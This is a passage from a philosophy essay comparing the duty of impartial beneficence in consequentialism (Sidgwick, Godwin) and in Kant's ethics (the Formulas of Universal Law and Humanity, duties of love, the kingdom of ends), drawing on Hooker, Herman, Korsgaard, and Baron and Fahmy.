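# Impartial Beneficence in Kantian Ethics and in Consequentialism

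## What impartial beneficence means, and the two kinds of theory that claim it

Impartial beneficence is the duty to promote the good of other people, whoever they are. Beneficence means acting for someone's good, whereas benevolence is only wishing them well. Philosophers usually attribute the duty to consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on the value of its outcome. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), whom textbooks set against the consequentialists, also held that everyone has a duty to help others and that all persons have equal worth. How far the Kantian and consequentialist duties agree depends a good deal on what one takes "impartial" to require.

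Suppose a woman has a thousand pounds to give away and is deciding who should get it. Her neighbour has lost her job and is behind with the rent. A man in another city, a compatriot she has never met, is in the same trouble. A stranger abroad will go blind without an operation that the money would cover.

The weakest form of impartial beneficence requires only *equal standing*, meaning that every person's ends give everyone a reason to help. The woman would fall short of this if she thought a foreigner's blindness was no concern of hers. She can meet this requirement and still give to the neighbour, because equal standing does not settle how the reasons compare when all three people are considered.

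*Equal weight* is a stronger requirement. In each choice of whom to help, equal needs count equally, whoever has them. The neighbour and the man in the other city now have equal priority, and living next door cannot break the tie. The stranger, whose need is greater, comes before both. Equal weight applies only to the choice between people. It does not determine how much the woman should give away, or permit her to steal so that she can give more.

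The strongest version is *maximizing*, which requires one to do whatever produces the largest equally weighted total of good. This requirement extends far beyond the choice among three people. If a second thousand pounds would do more good abroad than in her own account, she must send that too, and the same applies to a third.

Much of the dispute about Kant and consequentialism comes from confusing equal standing, equal weight and maximizing, which are claims of different strengths. A Kantian who shows that every person's ends matter has established equal standing, but can easily seem to have established maximizing. A critic who objects that Kantians let parents put their own children first has shown, at most, that Kantians reject equal weight, which they can do while still accepting equal standing.

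### Impartial toward whom, and in what respect

A person is impartial only toward a particular group and in a particular respect. On the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts for the broad sense of the word, a person is impartial toward a group in a given respect if what they do in that respect is not influenced by which members gain or lose by it. The entry's example is a professor with five children who is sitting on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children in the care she gives them, though she cares for them far more than for anyone else's. She is also impartial among the candidates, whom she judges by merit, though merit plays no part in how she cares for her children. Likewise, the woman with the thousand pounds might be scrupulously impartial among her compatriots with respect to religion but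 quite partial toward them over foreigners.

Impartiality in Gert's sense need not be good. If a father promises an heirloom to one son but then tosses a coin to decide whether that son or his brother gets it, he treats them impartially but wrongs the son he made the promise to.

Brad Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, thinks Gert's analysis also goes wrong for rules that specify who should benefit. One such rule is that people who made something together should share the proceeds in proportion to what each contributed. Anyone following it has to attend to who gets what, so on Gert's account they look partial. Hooker proposes instead that a person applies a rule impartially when they are guided only by the distinctions the rule treats as relevant. His example of someone who fails to do this is Ivan, who has some leeway in deciding what counts as a contribution and ranks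 strength above planning because he likes the strong more than the intelligent.

Hooker thinks impartiality can operate at three levels: directly guiding everyday decisions, applying rules, and assessing the rules themselves. Impartial application is the least controversial, since nearly everyone agrees that good rules should be applied impartially. But it does very little for strangers abroad, because one can apply a rule like "neighbours before foreigners" with perfect impartiality.

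As a direct guide to decisions, impartiality means counting a benefit to anyone, oneself included, as exactly as important as an equal benefit to anyone else. Hooker calls this impartial benevolence, but beneficence is the better word because the principle guides action. He argues that someone guided only by this principle would give money to Oxfam until others gained only slightly more than the giver lost. They would also divert an employer's money to Oxfam if they could get away with it, and give up both kidneys and their heart if that saved three people. Hooker finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree, but the theft and organ examples are objections to maximizing total benefit, not to giving equal benefits equal weight. Hooker himself requires equal weight within limits in some roles. He writes that someone running the UN's world food programme must treat the welfare of people of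 every religion, race and region as mattering equally, but may not commit fraud or murder to increase the total.

Most of the room for compromise lies in the assessment of rules. The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished first-order impartiality, which is impartiality in each action, from second-order impartiality, which is impartiality in justifying the rules that people act on. A parent who feeds her own child before a hungrier stranger's is partial at the first order. An impartial judge may still choose the rule she follows, for instance because protecting some space for each person's projects and relationships is best for everyone's autonomy and dignity. Hooker's rule consequentialism has this structure. It holds that the best rules are those whose general acceptance would do the most good, counting everyone equally, and Hooker expects those rules to leave considerable scope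 for partiality.

Second-order impartiality can be more or less demanding. Hooker imagines someone who assesses every moral rule by its effects on the best songwriters, purely because he finds them the most admirable people. He isn't a songwriter and knows none, so he has no bias toward himself or his friends, but he obviously isn't treating people as equals. Ruling out favouritism toward oneself and one's friends is therefore not enough without an account of equal concern. Hooker once argued that giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off was also a kind of partiality, but he has since withdrawn the complaint because impartiality alone cannot decide which distinctions between people are fundamental. If he is right, a moral theory has to base its account of equal concern on something other than impartiality.

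### The consequentialist version

Consequentialists need not be impartial. Douglas Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, defines act-consequentialism as the view that what ultimately makes an act right is that no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. Ethical egoism fits this definition, since the egoist ranks outcomes by how good they are for the egoist. A consequentialist theory is therefore impartial only if it ranks outcomes impartially. The form of consequentialism usually contrasted with Kant's ethics counts everyone's good equally, ranks outcomes the same way whoever is choosing, and requires each act to bring about the best outcome available.

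Henry Sidgwick gives the classic argument for that form in *Methods of Ethics*. He starts with a single person, whose good on the whole is made up of the good of different moments. The mere fact that one moment comes later than another is no reason to care less about it. Universal good is likewise made up of the good of different individuals. Sidgwick takes it as self-evident that no individual's good matters more than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is special reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. He adds a second principle, that as a rational being he is "bound to aim at good generally", not merely at some part of it. From these two principles he deduces that each of us must regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller or where we are less sure of knowing or achieving it.

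Because of those exceptions, Sidgwick thought that even someone aiming at universal good should in practice attend mainly to a limited number of people, roughly in proportion to how closely they are connected. So the woman might still be right to help her neighbour. But on Sidgwick's principles the reason would have to be something like her better knowledge of the neighbour's needs, rather than closeness itself, and that reason would disappear if a reliable charity could make up for her ignorance about the stranger.

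One can accept the principle about the universe and doubt the one about aiming. Thomas Nagel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, grants that everyone's good is equally important from that detached standpoint, but asks whether the standpoint should dominate our practical reasoning, given that each of us has a life of our own to live. That two people's good is equally important is a claim about value, and it takes a further premise to conclude what this woman must do with this money. Sidgwick offers that premise as self-evident. He also predicts that a "plain man" would think it wrong to seek his own happiness at the certain sacrifice of someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick may be right about cases where the man's pursuit of happiness causes the loss. It is much less clear that the plain man would agree where the "sacrifice" is only a benefit he failed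 to provide, as it is for someone deciding whether to give.

William Godwin (1756–1836), the founder of philosophical anarchism, had already given the most notorious illustration of the practical demand in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* of 1793. He imagines a fire in which only one of two people can be saved. One is Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write his *Telemachus*, a book that will improve the lives of thousands, and the other is a chambermaid. Godwin concludes that one must save Fénelon for the sake of those readers. He holds that this is so even if the chambermaid is one's own wife, mother or benefactor, and asks "What magic is there" in the pronoun "my".

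The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes this as a strong form of first-order impartiality. Godwin never gave up the case, though he changed the mother to a father from the second edition on. He did soften his surrounding views. By 1800 he was listing his "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the book's three main errors, and he came to think that ordinary attachments teach people how to benefit others and motivate them to do it. It is disputable whether he counts as a utilitarian, since he seems to have identified the general good with the development of the human intellect, and pleasure with its exercise.

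The fire example involves two separate claims. The first is that the chambermaid gets no extra consideration for being my mother, and giving everyone equal weight is enough to support that. The second is that Fénelon should be saved over her. Equal weight alone does not support this claim, because both people stand to lose their lives and so have equal needs. The second claim also requires maximizing, which means adding up the benefit to the readers of *Telemachus* and weighing it against the chambermaid's life.

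Godwin counted everyone's interests equally, including the readers', and did not think the archbishop intrinsically more important than the maid, yet he would save the archbishop and let her die. Defenders of such verdicts appeal to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal. Jailing every defendant for a year, guilty or innocent, is equal treatment, but it plainly fails to treat them as equals. In the fire, equal treatment would mean letting both people burn. It is still open to doubt whether leaving a woman to die for the benefit of a book's future readers treats her as an equal, and Kantians in particular are unlikely to think it does.

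### Common-sense deontology and Kant

Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are obligatory or forbidden even when complying does not produce the best outcome. The word is used for two quite different things, which have different implications for beneficence.

Common-sense deontology is a tidied-up version of what most people already believe. It has three main components. Constraints forbid certain acts, such as murder, even when one murder would prevent five others. Permissions allow people to give their own projects and interests more attention than an impartial tally would justify. Special obligations are duties people owe only to particular others, such as their children, because of a relationship. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century deontologist, complained that utilitarians overlook the "personal character of duty", by which he meant these relationships between friends or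 between parent and child.

Drawing on John Cottingham, Hooker says that the partiality common sense approves concerns one's own resources. A judge who decides a case in her cousin's favour is giving away something that was never hers, and Cottingham compares her to someone who feeds his cat another person's cream. The woman with the thousand pounds may therefore favour her neighbour if the money is hers, but not if she is spending a relief agency's budget. Partiality has limits even with one's own money and time. Hooker thinks it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when one could give a stranger an extra decade, and he admits there is a large grey area between that case and the easy ones.

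Kant looked for a single supreme principle of morality rather than starting from such a list. This principle, the categorical imperative, binds every rational agent whatever they happen to want, and he meant particular duties to follow from it. It doesn't mention friends, children or compatriots, so a Kantian has to derive any partiality from premises about rational beings in general, whereas a common-sense deontologist can treat special obligations as basic. Treating the two views as the same makes it look as if Kant must favour the neighbour simply because he is a deontologist.

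Portmore argues that an act-consequentialist can accept deontology, which he takes to be the view that there are constraints grounded in a duty to respect persons. His "Kantsequentialist" ranks the outcome in which she herself refrains from using someone as a mere means above the outcome in which she does so, because persons deserve respect. She will therefore refuse to commit one murder to prevent five. But her ranking depends on who is acting, so the theory differs from the consequentialism of Sidgwick and Godwin, on which it makes no difference who does the killing.

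### Kant's formulas

Kant stated his principle in several ways, chiefly in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). All of them apply to maxims. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and its full form is "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". The woman's maxim might be, "When I have money to spare, I will give it to people I know, in order to relieve their hardship." Kant evaluates this whole policy, including its purpose, rather than just the transfer of money.

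The Formula of Universal Law is the command to act only on maxims that one could at the same time will as a law for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in setting it out as a procedure. The agent states the maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature, and asks whether such a world is conceivable. If it is, the agent asks whether they could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

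The Formula of Humanity is the command to treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the rational capacity to set and pursue ends, not the biological species. The word "merely" allows for the ordinary ways people use one another. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, but pays a price the driver has agreed to, and so respects his capacity to choose. An end in itself is something whose worth does not depend on anyone's wanting it. This worth does not vary with rank, achievement or conduct, and Kant held that even the most vicious people keep it.

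Kant's third formula requires people to act only on maxims that could be laws in a kingdom of ends, an ideal union of all rational beings under common laws. Every member both makes the laws and is subject to them, an idea Kant also expressed in a separate formula about autonomy. He described the formulas as versions of "precisely the same law" but did not make clear in what sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most straightforward reading is that they generate the same duties.

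Those duties are either perfect or imperfect. A perfect duty requires or forbids a kind of act without exceptions for inclination. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end but leaves open which acts will serve it. In the universal-law procedure, a maxim violates a perfect duty if no one could conceive of it as a law of nature, and an imperfect duty if one could conceive of it as such a law but could not rationally will it. Kant's examples of perfect duties are not to kill oneself to escape suffering and not to make promises one does not intend to keep. His examples of imperfect duties are to develop one's talents and to contribute to the happiness of others. According to Thomas Hill, a perfect duty has the form "always" or "never", while an imperfect duty has at least the form "sometimes and to some extent".

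Beneficence is thus an imperfect duty for Kant, whatever the argument for it. Such a duty can include everyone in its scope and still let the woman with the thousand pounds decide which of the three people to help, though Kantians dispute the limits of that choice.

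## From treating humanity as an end to a duty to help everyone

In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant derives the duty of beneficence from the Formula of Universal Law and again from the Formula of Humanity. The first argument starts from the fact that the person who could help may one day need help too, while the second starts from the worth of the person who needs it now. The two arguments invite different objections, and it is not obvious that they support a duty of the same breadth. Kant returned to beneficence in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he worked out his system of particular duties.

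### The worth of the person in need

In Jonathan Bennett's 2005 English version of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant reaches the Formula of Humanity by asking what could support an unconditional command. Ordinary ends cannot support one. An opera ticket would be worth nothing if nobody loved opera, so "buy a ticket" is good advice only for people who do. Kant reasons that if a command binds everyone, it must rest on an end in itself, and he maintains that persons are such ends. He argues that each of us necessarily regards our own existence this way, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground. He admits in a note that he is only postulating the claim about other rational beings, and he puts off his reasons until the final chapter.

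Persons are ends in themselves, and in deliberation they serve mainly as limits on what anyone may do. They are not goals to bring about, like a finished house, because they already exist. A borrower who makes a promise he does not intend to keep oversteps these limits, because the lender could not agree to a plan that works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

If that were all, the woman with the thousand pounds could keep her money with a clear conscience, since she deceives and robs nobody. Kant replies that leaving people alone puts her in only "negative" agreement with their humanity. He grants that humanity could survive if nobody added to anyone's happiness and nobody took any away. Positive agreement requires more, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

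1. Every person is an end in itself.
2. Every person naturally has their own happiness as an end.
3. Someone who neither damages nor assists another's pursuit of happiness agrees with that person's humanity only negatively.
4. Treating a person fully as an end in itself requires positive agreement as well.
5. Positive agreement with a being that sets ends consists in making its ends, as far as possible, one's own.
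6. Everyone must therefore try to further other people's ends as far as they can.

Kant says very little to support the demand for positive agreement. He remarks that the thought of someone as an end in itself should have its "full effect" on me. He applies the same contrast to a person's own talents, where someone who neglects them may not damage the humanity in himself but does nothing to further it. Kant evidently thought that one could fail humanity by omission, which is plausible enough for a capacity that people have to develop and can exercise well only in decent conditions.

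Kantian beneficence serves the recipient's own ends. In *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, Baron and Fahmy stress that a benefactor must go by the other person's idea of happiness, except with young children and the insane, and may not force a gift on anyone. If the neighbour wants to stay in a flat that the woman finds dreary, paying for a nicer one elsewhere does not further the neighbour's end. The woman may still decline to fund something she thinks will make nobody happy, and she must not support an immoral end. Baron and Fahmy also argue that the duty extends beyond emergencies. Kant often describes it as a duty to make other people's ends one's own, and those ends include personal projects as well as meals and medicine.

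This argument establishes equal standing. Its premise covers every person, so the woman has a reason to help the stranger abroad even though they will never meet. And if all persons are ends in themselves, with a worth that has no degrees, she cannot put her neighbour first on the grounds that the neighbour is worth more. But the argument does not establish equal weight, because it does not rule out other grounds for preference, such as gratitude or a promise.

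The phrase "as far as he can" concerns each person's effort. It may suggest maximizing, but Kant's argument does not involve adding one person's happiness to another's or ranking the totals. Baron and Fahmy note that the phrase fits poorly with Kant's classification of beneficence as an imperfect duty, and that in the later work he allowed room for doing more or less.

### The helper's own needs

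The universal-law argument concerns a prosperous man who sees other people struggling and asks what concern it is of his. He will not take anything from them, or even envy them, but he has no wish to contribute to their welfare. Kant allows that everyone could live by this maxim. He even thinks the result would be better than a world where people gush about sympathy and cheat one another at every opportunity. But he denies that the man can will it:

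1. The man proposes never to help anyone.
2. If his maxim were a law of nature, nobody would help anybody.
3. He has needs, and there can be times when only other people could meet them.
4. At those times he would will that they help him.
5. In willing his maxim as a law, he would therefore will away the very help that he wills to have.
6. He cannot consistently will the law, so he may not act on the maxim.

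The case of the prosperous man does not by itself establish even equal standing. It rules out only never helping anyone, which one can avoid by helping someone sometimes. A man who helps only his compatriots acts on a different maxim, which needs its own test. Perhaps he could not will that maxim either, since he might fall ill abroad, or a famine might leave all his compatriots as hungry as he is.

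Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (the title under which Thomas Abbott translated the introduction to the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*), gets closer by starting from something that everybody demands of others:

1. Everyone inevitably wants their own happiness.
2. Nobody can separate this from wanting others to help them in case of need, so each person makes himself an end for others.
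3. His demand can bind others only as part of a law that holds for everyone.
4. Such a law also binds him to make others his ends.
5. The happiness of others is therefore an end that everyone has a duty to adopt.

The earlier argument required only that the prosperous man give up his policy of never helping anyone. Now he must make other people's happiness one of his aims and sacrifice part of his own welfare for it without hoping for anything in return. Kant limits this sacrifice because a maxim of giving up one's own true needs for the happiness of others would contradict itself as a universal law. He leaves each person to judge what their true needs are.

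### Everyone, the agent included

Kant is most explicit about the scope of the duty in the body of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he argues from a principle of equality. I want everyone else to be benevolent to me, so I ought to be benevolent to everyone else. But "everyone else" leaves me out, and a law that left anyone out would not be universal, so the law of benevolence must include me too. It permits me to be benevolent to myself, provided I am benevolent to everyone else.

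Kant permits people to pursue their own happiness but does not make it a duty, because he thinks they already want it and duty constrains people to adopt ends reluctantly. Kant's agent may therefore look after himself as long as he also looks after others, though the principle does not specify how to balance the two. In Sidgwick's theory, by contrast, the agent must accept a loss whenever someone else would certainly gain more.

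The principle of equality gives everyone, including the agent, equal standing, in that everyone has a duty to help and is eligible to receive help. It does not give everyone equal weight. The principle is also primarily about benevolence, and Kant observes that benevolent wishes can be unlimited because they do not involve doing anything. But when people act, he lets them vary their help according to how close they are to the recipient.

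A little further on, Kant applies the universal-law reasoning to beneficence. Everyone in need wishes for help. But if a man openly made it his maxim to refuse help to others, everyone else would refuse him in turn, or would at least have the right to. Without mentioning nation, family or faith, Kant concludes that people owe each other beneficence as fellow human beings, rational creatures with needs whom nature has put in one dwelling place so that they can help one another.

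### The man who wants no help

Sidgwick accepted Kant's conclusion about beneficence and thought it agreed with his own principles, but he found Kant's arguments for it unconvincing. He objected first that Kant has no right to assume that everyone in need wants help. That is an empirical claim, and Kant says that the basis of moral obligation must be a priori, or independent of experience. Sidgwick could imagine someone so independent, and so averse to being in anyone's debt, that he would endure any hardship rather than accept help.

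Relying on general facts about human beings is less damaging to Kant's method than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of the specific duties in *The Metaphysics of Morals* apparently rely on such facts, although some interpreters think Kant was using an idealized model of human beings instead. Kant can hold that the test of universal law is a priori while admitting that applying it requires some knowledge of people. In the *Groundwork* he says that moral laws require a power of judgment sharpened by experience, partly to pick out the cases they apply to.

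The independent man is a more troublesome counterexample because the facts may be different in his case. Kant had already thought of him. In a note to the *Groundwork*, he says that "Don't do to others what you wouldn't want done to you" can't be the basis for duties of benevolence, because many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. Kant must therefore have believed that his own test depended on whether the man can rationally will the law, not on what he would gladly accept. But Kant never explains at any length why the man can't will it.

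Sidgwick's other objection is that even if everyone wants help when in distress, a strong man might weigh the chances over his whole life and conclude that he and people like him would do better if nobody helped anybody. He would occasionally suffer from going without help, but he would save all the trouble of assisting the weak. There seems to be no contradiction in his will, any more than in that of someone who declines to buy insurance and later wishes he had.

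The comparison with insurance also prompts the objection that Kant's argument is merely prudential. If the reason to help others is that we may need help ourselves, Kant seems to have based a duty on self-interest, contrary to his own moral theory.

Kant explicitly rejects that reading. He writes in the *Groundwork* that I should further the happiness of others solely because I cannot will, as a universal law, a maxim that excludes it, and not because their happiness serves some preference of mine. The argument would also be weak if it were prudential, because the prosperous man's refusal will not actually cause everyone else to stop helping, and a prudent egoist would keep quiet about his maxim and accept whatever help he could get. The man's own need matters to the argument because it is something he wills and must therefore reconcile with the law he proposes for everyone. Kant's remark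 that others would at least have the *right* to refuse him fits this reading, since the man has lost his claim to their help whether or not they continue to give it.

That deals with the motive but not with the strong man, who has willed the law after calculating his own advantage. Barbara Herman, a leading contemporary Kantian, replies that he is not entitled to make that calculation. A person can abandon most ends when they become too difficult to pursue, as someone who cannot afford to sail can take up walking. But people also have needs that they must meet to go on acting for ends at all, and no gain in convenience can compensate for losing the ability to act. No human being can be sure of always meeting these needs alone. So the strong man is risking his ability to act, which a rational agent cannot treat as something to gamble with, however good the odds. The same applies to the independent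 man, who can reduce his wishes like a Stoic but still needs to stay alive and sane.

Christine Korsgaard finds the contradiction in the nature of willing. To will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means, so any being that wills ends has an interest in means being available, whatever its ends are. Other people's help is a means to nearly every end. Kant's example of the idle man in the *Groundwork* gives this reading some support. He says there that a rational being necessarily wills the development of his abilities because they serve all sorts of possible purposes, and the same reasoning presumably applies to help.

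Herman's reply to Sidgwick seems better than Korsgaard's. The strong man can tell Korsgaard that a law of mutual aid would also deprive him of means, namely the time and money he spent on others, so he would have to calculate whether he comes out ahead. Herman avoids the calculation by giving some needs absolute priority, but as a result her argument supports a smaller duty than the one Baron and Fahmy find in Kant. It covers the stranger's operation and probably the neighbour's rent, but not a friend's amateur opera company. Someone who would sincerely rather die than accept help also remains a problem, unless Kant can rely on his separate view that people may not throw away their own rational agency.

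### Whether the Formula of Humanity does better

The Formula of Humanity avoids these problems because its argument doesn't depend on the helper's own wishes. If the stranger abroad is an end in itself, her ends have a claim on the independent man whatever he would want in her place, so the argument is clearly not one from prudence. The difficulty is in moving from valuing a person's humanity to furthering the ends that the person happens to have.

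Sidgwick thought that step was a fallacy. Humanity, in Kant's sense, is a person's rational nature. But most of the ends people have, such as owning a boat or marrying a particular man, come from desires, which Kant treats as non-rational. Sidgwick could not see why the absolute worth of someone's reason should oblige others to serve her desires.

Kant can fairly answer that a desire is not yet an end. He holds that nobody can have an end without making it his own, which is always an act of freedom. A woman may long for a boat for years, but it becomes her end only when she decides to get one. Baron and Fahmy accordingly describe personal ends as expressions of the capacity to set ends freely. On this view, someone who helps her buy the boat is cooperating with her choice, which her desire only suggested.

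Even so, one can value a capacity without valuing everything people do with it. A judge may care deeply about the right to sue without wanting any particular plaintiff to win. Similarly, someone could respect the stranger's capacity to set ends by protecting it, without caring whether she achieves them. This would already be a substantial duty, since hunger, untreated illness and lack of schooling can all damage our rational capacities. Formosa's *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, which builds a Kantian ethics on the Formula of Humanity, emphasizes how vulnerable these capacities are. But Kant concluded that we must further people's ends, which requires much more than protecting their capacity to choose them.

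Bader gives another reason for hesitation in *The dignity of humanity*. He thinks it is misleading to speak of the *value* of humanity, and prefers to call humanity a status that makes someone a member of the domain over which maxims must be universalizable. If he is right, there is no quantity of value to increase. The status of humanity determines whom we must take into account, but to find out what we must do for them, we have to ask again which maxims could be universal laws. We then face the problem of Sidgwick's self-reliant man again, and Kant's two derivations would be much less independent than they appear.

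Korsgaard has tried to bridge the gap by starting from people's pursuit of their own ends. When people pursue an end, they treat it as worth pursuing, and on her interpretation of Kant, their rational choice makes it so. They thereby treat their own rational choice as a source of worth. They have no basis for denying the same power to anyone else's rational choice, so other people's permissible ends must be good as well. But this argument may prove only that everyone has reason to pursue their own ends. A woman who takes up the oboe has a reason to practise, and consistency requires her to admit that another beginner has a reason to practise too. She would need a further argument to conclude that she has a reason to help pay for his lessons.

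The step seems sound in a weaker form. To set an end is to try to achieve it, and Baron and Fahmy point out that human beings can achieve most of their ends only with some help from others. It would be odd to profess respect for other people's capacity to set ends while being completely indifferent to whether they ever achieved any. So respect for humanity plausibly rules out indifference to anyone, since everyone has humanity. It is much less clear that it requires people to further each other's ends as far as they can. Kant's later language about doing more or less fits the argument better.

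It is unclear whether Kant still relied on this argument in 1797. Fahmy (2010) observes in *Kantian Practical Love* that his later account of the duties of love never mentions the absolute worth of humanity. She is right about the chapters on those duties, but the introduction comes close to the old argument. Kant writes there that everyone has a duty to make mankind in general their end, and that it is not enough to refrain from using people merely as means, since one could do that and still be indifferent to them. He argues that practical reason, as the faculty of setting ends, would contradict itself if it took no interest in what can be an end for human beings. He concedes that this falls short of a proof, and he is right, because a faculty of setting ends need not adopt every end that somebody could set.

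Equal dignity may be a firmer starting point for the claim about scope. Formosa holds that people have dignity despite the many imperfections of their rational capacities, so a cleverer person does not have more of it. Houston Smit and Mark Timmons draw two principles of impartiality from equal dignity, one negative and one positive, which are easiest to understand alongside Kant's contrast between negative and positive agreement. Read this way, negative impartiality forbids treating anyone as though they mattered less than other people, or oneself as though one mattered more. Positive impartiality requires one to take up everyone else's ends as reasons to act.

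The woman with the thousand pounds would violate the negative requirement if she passed over the stranger because she thought foreigners count for less, and the positive one if she saw the stranger's blindness as no reason at all to help. She could satisfy both and still pay the neighbour's rent. Equal dignity implies equal weight only if favouring a person always expresses a higher opinion of that person's worth, but parents who feed their own children first usually don't think their children are worth more than others.

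### Love as a policy

Kant called beneficence a duty of love, which seems to conflict with his own principles. He says that love is a feeling, and that nobody can feel something because they ought to. And if the duty depended on affection, the woman would owe something to the neighbour she is fond of but nothing to the stranger.

Kant solves this by distinguishing practical love from love as a feeling. In the *Groundwork* he takes the biblical command to love one's neighbour, and even one's enemy, as a command to do them good from duty. This kind of love lies in the will and its principles of action, so a person can adopt it towards someone they feel nothing for or even dislike. Kant held that we must do good to others whether we love them or not, and added sadly that our species is not especially lovable once we know it better. He expected that people who often help others, and see their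 help succeed, would come to love those they have helped.

Fahmy accepts this as an account of the *Groundwork* but finds a richer one in Kant's later work. If practical love were just a policy of helping people, it would be the same as the duty of beneficence, which Kant lists separately. Kant also counts envy and malice as vices opposed to love, even when a person does not act on them. Suppose the woman pays for the stranger's operation and is secretly delighted to hear that it has failed. She has followed her policy, but it is hard to believe that she has made the stranger's happiness her end. Fahmy concludes that practical love is a duty to cultivate a benevolent disposition, so that we come to take satisfaction in other people's well-being, for example when we learn that rain has fallen in a distant country after a drought.

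This reading of the later texts is convincing, and it doesn't turn the duty into a command to feel, because one can work at a disposition without being able to summon the feeling on demand. The two readings give the duty the same scope. Whether the woman has to adopt a policy or cultivate a disposition, it must extend to every human being, and Kant says she owes this to people whether or not she finds them worthy of love.

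Near the end of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant distinguishes a philanthropist, who merely loves human beings, from a *friend of human beings*, who also bears in mind that they are his equals and that he is under an obligation himself when he puts them under one by helping them. Kant compares all human beings to brothers under one father who wants every one of them to be happy. This thought of equality guards against the pride of people who can afford to be generous. A patron and his dependant may love each other, but Kant would not call them friends, because they do not owe each other equal respect.

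Kant was unusually alert to how help can humiliate. In passages that Baron and Fahmy quote, he tells the rich benefactor to avoid any appearance of wanting to bind the recipient, to act as though the recipient did him an honour by accepting, and preferably to give in secret. He also doubts that the rich deserve much credit for giving, because they mostly owe their wealth to unjust government, which also leaves others in need of their help. He asks whether their gifts should be called beneficence at all. So the equality that matters to him here concerns how benefactor and recipient stand towards each other, and it does not determine how the benefactor should divide the money.

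### Helping only those who can repay

Suppose a man's maxim is "When people need help, I will help only those who can repay me, so that I never lose by it." There is nothing wrong with expecting repayment on a given occasion, as people do when they lend money. If the maxim is wrong, it is because it rules out ever helping those who cannot repay him.

Under the Formula of Universal Law, the man must first imagine a world in which everyone acts as he does. Such a world is conceivable, since help would take the form of loans. But to will it, he has to accept that nobody will help him when he cannot repay, which is often when a person needs help most. Everyone is unable to repay at the start of life, and many people are again at the end. A very rich man might imagine that he could always repay. He resembles Sidgwick's strong man, with wealth in place of strength, and Herman can answer that no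 fortune is safe enough to stake one's whole capacity to act on it.

The maxim fails the Formula of Humanity for a different reason. The man does not use the stranger abroad merely as a means, because he does not use her at all. His maxim agrees with her humanity only negatively, which Kant thought insufficient. Her blindness would start to matter to him if she came into money, which means he gives no weight to her ends as such.

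He doesn't treat the people he does help much better. Baron and Fahmy remark that someone who helps only when confident of advancing their own interests cannot really have embraced the happiness of others as an end. The man helps his neighbour with her rent in order to be repaid, so her happiness is only a means to that end.

If he changes his maxim to "I help only people in my own street", he fails again, though less obviously. A flood could ruin everyone in the street at once, and he could not then will that people elsewhere ignore them. People in other streets are also ends in themselves. But a woman could resolve to help the people in her street first, and others when she can. She can will this as a law, because she could still turn to strangers if her neighbours did not help her. She also does not treat anyone's ends as though they counted for nothing. Kant's derivations therefore do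 not show that she acts wrongly, even when she gives money to a neighbour who needs it less than a stranger does. Showing that would require a premise about how to compare different people's needs, and neither derivation contains one.

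## What the kingdom of ends adds

Kant's third formula might supply the missing premise about whose needs come first, because the members of a kingdom of ends make laws and could make one about helping. Kant introduces this kingdom in the *Groundwork* (4:433–439). The formula is more useful for excluding rules than for choosing among those that remain.

### Common laws and a whole of ends

By a kingdom, Kant means "the systematic union of different rational beings through shared laws", which every member both gives and obeys. He also allows for a sovereign, who gives laws without being subject to anyone else's will. No human being could be sovereign, because the role requires complete independence, unlimited power and no needs. Duty applies to all members equally but not to the sovereign. Since the sovereign also has no needs for others to relieve, the duty of beneficence holds only between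 members.

Kant says that to conceive of this union, we must abstract from the personal differences between rational beings and from the content of their private ends. Suppose one member wants to restore old clocks and another wants to raise six children. Someone thinking about the laws of the kingdom ignores what these ends are and who has which, but still recognizes that members have ends. What remains is "a whole of all ends in systematic connection", which includes the members themselves, as ends in themselves, and the ends that each may set.

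Ends can form a whole even when we ignore what they are, because an end belongs to Kant's whole if its owner can pursue it under laws that hold for everyone. Restoring clocks qualifies, but getting them by fraud does not. Road traffic is a rough analogy. Drivers travel to different places under one code, and the people who write the code only need to know that drivers have destinations and can collide.

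Kant wants a closer connection between the members of the kingdom than a traffic code creates between drivers, since a traffic code only keeps them out of one another's way. He writes that the laws of the kingdom concern the relation of its members to each other "as ends and means". So the members are supposed to be useful to one another as well as harmless, which fits the positive duty he has already drawn from the Formula of Humanity.

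Pendlebury, in *The Will of All in Kant's Groundwork*, contrasts this union with a weaker kind of universality, using Kant's remarks on happiness in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. Everyone wants happiness, but each person wants their own, so they have no common object. Kant expected "the worst conflict" if everyone made this wish their law, and any harmony would be a matter of luck. Pendlebury calls the weaker kind maxim-universality, which means that everyone acts on the same maxim. Systematic universality means that everyone's ends fit together so reliably that their wills are, in a sense, one.

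In Korsgaard's example of killing for revenge, which Pendlebury discusses, a vengeful man can will that everyone take revenge, since this would not make his own revenge any harder, and he may be willing to avoid giving anyone cause to kill him. His maxim seems to pass the universal-law test, yet it is hard to see how his victim could endorse it.

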